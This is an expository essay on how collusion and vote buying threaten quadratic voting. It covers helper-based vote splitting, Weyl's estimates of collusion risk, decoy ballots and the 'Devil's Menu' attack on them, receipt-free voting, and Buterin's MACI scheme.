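The million-dollar price applies only if the rich person casts all the votes herself. One person who casts 100 votes pays 10,000 units, but 100 people who cast one vote each pay 100 units in total. A buyer can reimburse 100 indifferent people, add a fee of 20 units each, and get the same 100 votes for 2,100 units. The rich person facing 1,000 poor voters could get 1,001 votes through 1,001 helpers for $1,001 plus their fees.

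When *M* people split *V* votes equally, the total cost is *V*²/*M*. Each extra vote then costs 1/*M* of what it would cost one person buying the same total, so the buyer also wants more votes. Someone who would buy 10 votes alone would buy 1,000 through 100 helpers if their fees were small and the chance of deciding the result stayed the same.

Goodman and Porter show how few helpers it can take. In their example, a proposal would cost 200 people $1.01 each but benefit one person by $100 and three others by $1 each. Everyone thinks an extra vote has a 1 in 25 chance of deciding the result. The opponents buy 4.04 votes in total. The main supporter buys two votes for $4 and her three allies buy almost no votes, so the proposal fails, as it should.

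If she instead splits her $4 equally among the four supporters, each can buy one vote. Goodman and Porter add the 0.02 votes that each ally would have bought anyway and conclude that the proposal passes by 4.06 to 4.04. Strictly, they can't add those votes, because an extra 0.02 votes costs about four cents once someone already has a whole vote. But she can win by adding another ten cents, and with three helpers she would want to spend about $16.

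Equal credits don't solve the problem either. Suppose two people have 100 credits each and favour different projects. Alone, each can give her favourite 10 votes. If both put 50 credits into each project, each project gets about 14 votes, because a voter's first votes for a project take fewer credits than later ones. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives this gain, a factor of √2.

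People who disagree can also save credits by agreeing not to cast votes that would cancel out. In an example from *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024), five people would cast 7, 5 and 1 votes for an option and 9 and 1 against it, for a net total of 3 in favour at a cost of 157 credits. If one supporter instead casts two votes, another casts one and the other three people cast none, the net total is still 3 but the cost is only 5 credits. Nobody spends more than before, and the group saves 152 credits for other issues.

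#### Is this worse than under ordinary voting?

In his blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a group that votes as a block has an extra advantage under quadratic voting, because it also has a reason to buy more votes. He later added a correction, saying that larger groups keep gaining from internal vote trading under ordinary voting too.

A commenter on the post argued the opposite. Suppose *x* votes cost *x* to the power *p*. When *p* is 1, buyers gain nothing by spreading their votes among helpers. The gain grows as *p* rises. One person, one vote is the extreme case, where nobody can buy a second vote at any price, so anyone who wants more influence must get it from other people.

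The commenter is right about the incentive, but quadratic voting also gives the buyer more people to pay. In the town of 1,000 with 400 supporters, the buyer gained nothing by paying supporters, because they all voted already. Under quadratic voting, the buyer can pay all 400 to cast more votes. Because they already support the cause, the buyer needs to pay them little more than the votes cost.

### Weyl's replies

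Weyl accepts that collusion helps its participants, and asks how large a group would have to be to do serious harm. He uses California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage as an example and assumes the worst case, in which the people with the strongest views on the losing side collude.

| What limits the group | Number of people needed to do serious harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing: members keep their promises and nobody else suspects | 3 to 7 |
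| Members break their promises when it pays | nearly 100 |
| The public expects collusion | roughly 1,000 |

The first row is not reassuring, since seven people could easily keep a secret. Weyl's first defence is that each member is tempted to buy fewer votes than she promised and leave the cost to the others. This works well if the two sides' total stakes are almost equal, but less well if one side is clearly ahead, because once some members have bought half the votes they need, the others can cheaply buy the rest.

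His second defence is the public's reaction. If people suspect a plot, they think a tie is more likely and buy more votes themselves, which makes the election more expensive to steal. Weyl adds that the authorities could make collusion illegal and reward informers. A group of 100 rich and opinionated people would also be fairly easy to identify.

The same reasoning applies to someone who votes under several names. Weyl estimates that one person with one or two dozen false identities could do real damage in California if nobody expected it, but would need hundreds of thousands if people expected it. Getting a few dozen identities is hard where officials check documents, but easy on many blockchains, where one person can open any number of accounts.

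These numbers are rough. Weyl doesn't prove his results rigorously, though he is at least 90% confident in the main ones. The numbers also depend on how common extreme stakes are. If no one's stake can exceed a fixed limit, two people may be enough to do harm in the unsuspected case, no matter how large the electorate is.

Weyl's colluders also care about the outcome, unlike the buyer's 100 indifferent helpers, so they have some reason to vote as agreed. An indifferent helper would rather keep the money and not vote, so the buyer has to check on her. None of Weyl's replies relies on the secret ballot, but secrecy should work better against hired helpers than against his colluders. Georgescu and colleagues call complete secrecy the main way to prevent such manipulation. They add that collusion is mostly a danger in small elections, since a group large enough to spoil a big one would struggle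 to coordinate.

### Ballots that don't count

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed decoy ballots in 2016 for a system in which a small random sample of citizens decides an issue for everyone. Officials send everyone a ballot but count only those of the sample. Each citizen knows whether her own ballot is real, but a buyer can't tell. Selling a decoy therefore helps the public by wasting the buyer's money. Parkes and colleagues showed in 2017 that, under some assumptions, decoys deter a buyer with a limited budget.

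Suppose a town has ten districts of 1,000 people. In each district, 100 people have real ballots and 900 have decoys. People with real ballots will sell them for anything over $20, and people with decoys will accept any payment. The buyer wants all the real ballots in six districts, which is 600 of the town's 1,000 real ballots.

Without decoys, the buyer would pay 600 people $20.01 each, or $12,006. With decoys, the buyer would have to offer $20.01 to all 6,000 people in the six districts, or $120,060. A buyer who had only $12,006 would get about 60 real ballots.

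### The Devil's Menu

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2017), in *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots*, describe a way to buy the real ballots without paying much for the decoys. They call it the Devil's Menu. The buyer asks everyone in the town to apply for one of two slots, with these prices:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer chooses your district | $20.01 | 2 cents |
| The buyer doesn't choose your district | 1 cent | 2 cents |

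The buyer then divides the number of slot 1 applicants in each district by the number of real ballots there. The six districts with the lowest ratios win, and the buyer breaks ties by drawing lots. Once people know their price, they can sell or keep their ballots.

Someone with a real ballot loses nothing by applying for slot 1. If the buyer chooses her district, she gets $20.01, and if not, she keeps her ballot. The price in slot 2 is never high enough to make her sell.

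Suppose all the real voters have applied for slot 1 and all the decoy holders for slot 2. Every district has 100 applicants for slot 1 and 100 real ballots, so all ten tie. A decoy holder gets 2 cents whether or not her district wins. If she switches to slot 1 to try for $20.01, her district has 101 applicants for that slot and ranks last, so she gets 1 cent. She therefore stays in slot 2, and the buyer has sorted the real ballots from the decoys for $12,186.

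This simple menu can also be very expensive for the buyer. Suppose everyone in town applies for slot 1. The districts tie again, and each decoy holder has a 60% chance of $20.01, worth about $12. Moving to slot 2 would guarantee that her district wins but pay her only 2 cents. So nobody moves, and the buyer pays the full $120,060.

Gersbach and colleagues offer two ways to rule out this second pattern. One is for the buyer to raise the slot 2 price in chosen districts to $12.02, slightly more than a decoy holder can expect from slot 1 when everyone chooses it. This works, but the buyer then pays $12.02 for each of 5,400 decoys.

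The cheaper solution is to make the slot 2 price depend on how a district wins. Slot 2 pays $19.99 if the district wins outright because its ratio is lower than the rest, and 3 cents if it wins only by lot. When too many decoy holders are in slot 1, any one of them can move to slot 2, make her district win outright and collect $19.99. They keep moving until only real voters are left in slot 1. All the districts are then tied, so none wins outright and the buyer never pays the $19.99. Dal Bó's developer used a similar trick, offering neighbours a large sum in a situation that never arose.

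| Method | Price of a decoy in a chosen district | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The town has no decoys | – | $12,006 |
| One price for every ballot | $20.01 | $120,060 |
| Menu with a $12.02 price for slot 2 | $12.02 | $76,986 |
| Menu with different prices for outright winners | 3 cents | $12,240 |

With the last menu, decoys raise the buyer's costs by only about 2%.

#### What the attack needs

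Citizens must trust the buyer to follow the rules and pay. Gersbach and colleagues suggest using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out a deal automatically. Citizens must also believe the buyer has enough money. A visible budget of $120,060 is sufficient, even though the buyer expects to spend about a tenth of it.

The buyer also has to know how many real ballots each district has. Election officials could make that number harder to know by varying it at random. The buyer could still offer the menu based on the average number, but would pay some decoy holders the full $20.01.

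The calculation assumes that every real voter has the same reservation price. In practice the buyer would have to set a price high enough for most of them and would overpay those willing to sell for less. Real voters who support the buyer's side also behave like decoy holders, because they don't mind if the buyer uses their ballots, so the buyer has to estimate how many there are.

Finally, the attack assumes that decoy holders want only money. The original scheme relies on public-spirited citizens selling their decoys, and the same people could sabotage the menu. One saboteur who applies for slot 1 eliminates only her own district, and another takes its place. But if 50 decoy holders in every district did the same, the districts would tie again and the buyer would spend about $6,000 on 300 worthless ballots. Sabotage on that scale would take some organisation. Gersbach and colleagues prove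 their results mathematically but don't test them on people, so it is unclear whether ordinary citizens would sort themselves as neatly as the model predicts.

### Votes that nobody can prove

Both designs depend on limiting what sellers can prove. Decoys would be useless if the holder of a real ballot could show that it was real, and the buyer could safely pay a helper who could show how she voted. Cryptographers call a system *receipt-free* if a voter can't prove how she voted, even if she wants to. This is stricter than ordinary privacy, which only lets her keep her vote secret.

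Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, define secrecy in this strict way, with an exception for what anyone can work out from the published result, since a unanimous vote reveals how everyone voted. They also show that quadratic voting has to hide more than an ordinary election does. Suppose votes start at one cent and officials publish a list of the amounts people spent, without names or sides. A buyer can tell a supporter to spend exactly $42.13 and then look for that number on the list. He doesn't need the list to show which side she voted for, because he chose her for already agreeing with him.

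Two such supporters cast about 130 votes for $84.26, half the $168.52 that one person would pay for the same number. Park and Rivest therefore want officials to publish only the totals. They illustrate this with a polling station that sells blocks of wax. A voter who wants *v* votes pays *v*² in cash, receives a block of mass *v* and drops it into her candidate's container. Officials melt the wax before they open and weigh the containers, so nobody can learn the size of any one block.

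Voting from home makes this kind of secrecy much harder, because a buyer can watch the seller fill in her ballot. Goodman and Porter point out that postal and internet voting make voting easier but also let sellers prove that they kept their side of the deal.

Some designs give voters receipts that are meant to be unreliable as evidence of how they voted. In *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026), each receipt carries random pseudonyms, some of which belong to other people's votes. A buyer might offer cryptocurrency to the first person to submit a pseudonym linked to a vote for his candidate. But several people receive the same pseudonym at about the same time, so the real voter would have to submit it before the others to get the reward. The paper claims only that this would "somewhat mitigate" the problem. It adds that the public would notice any large vote-buying operation,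 and that officials could go back to voting by hand.

#### Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has argued that votes must be so private that voters themselves can't prove them. The online discussion *quadratic voting and collusion* quotes his warning that quadratic systems otherwise collapse into one dollar, one vote. In 2019 he proposed Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, or MACI, for votes on a blockchain:

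1. Each voter registers a public key. She keeps the matching private key, which she uses to sign her votes.
2. She encrypts each vote so that only a coordinator can read it, and posts it on the blockchain.
3. At any time during the vote, she can send an encrypted message that replaces her key. Votes she signs with the old key after that don't count.
4. The coordinator counts the valid votes and publishes the result with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the count is correct without revealing anyone's vote.

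A seller can secretly replace her key, use the old key to sign the vote the buyer wants, and show him the message. He can check that she sent it, but not that it counts. This leaves him in the same position as New York's party workers after 1890, who could pay a man to switch his vote but couldn't see his ballot.

The coordinator can't falsify the count without failing the proof, but can read every vote. A corrupt coordinator could therefore tell the buyer which voters had broken their deal.

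MACI also doesn't stop payments to abstain. Registration is public, so a buyer can pay opponents not to register and then check the list. Checking whether a registered voter abstained is harder, because she can post her encrypted vote from an unrelated account.

A voter can sell her key instead of her vote. If she hands over a key she has been using, the buyer can't be sure she hasn't already replaced it. But he can create the pair of keys himself and give her only the public one to register. The public list then shows him that she has registered it, and since she never has the private key, she can neither vote nor switch to a new key. Protected hardware of the kind dark DAOs use could have the same effect by holding the private key and proving to the buyer that she can't get it out.
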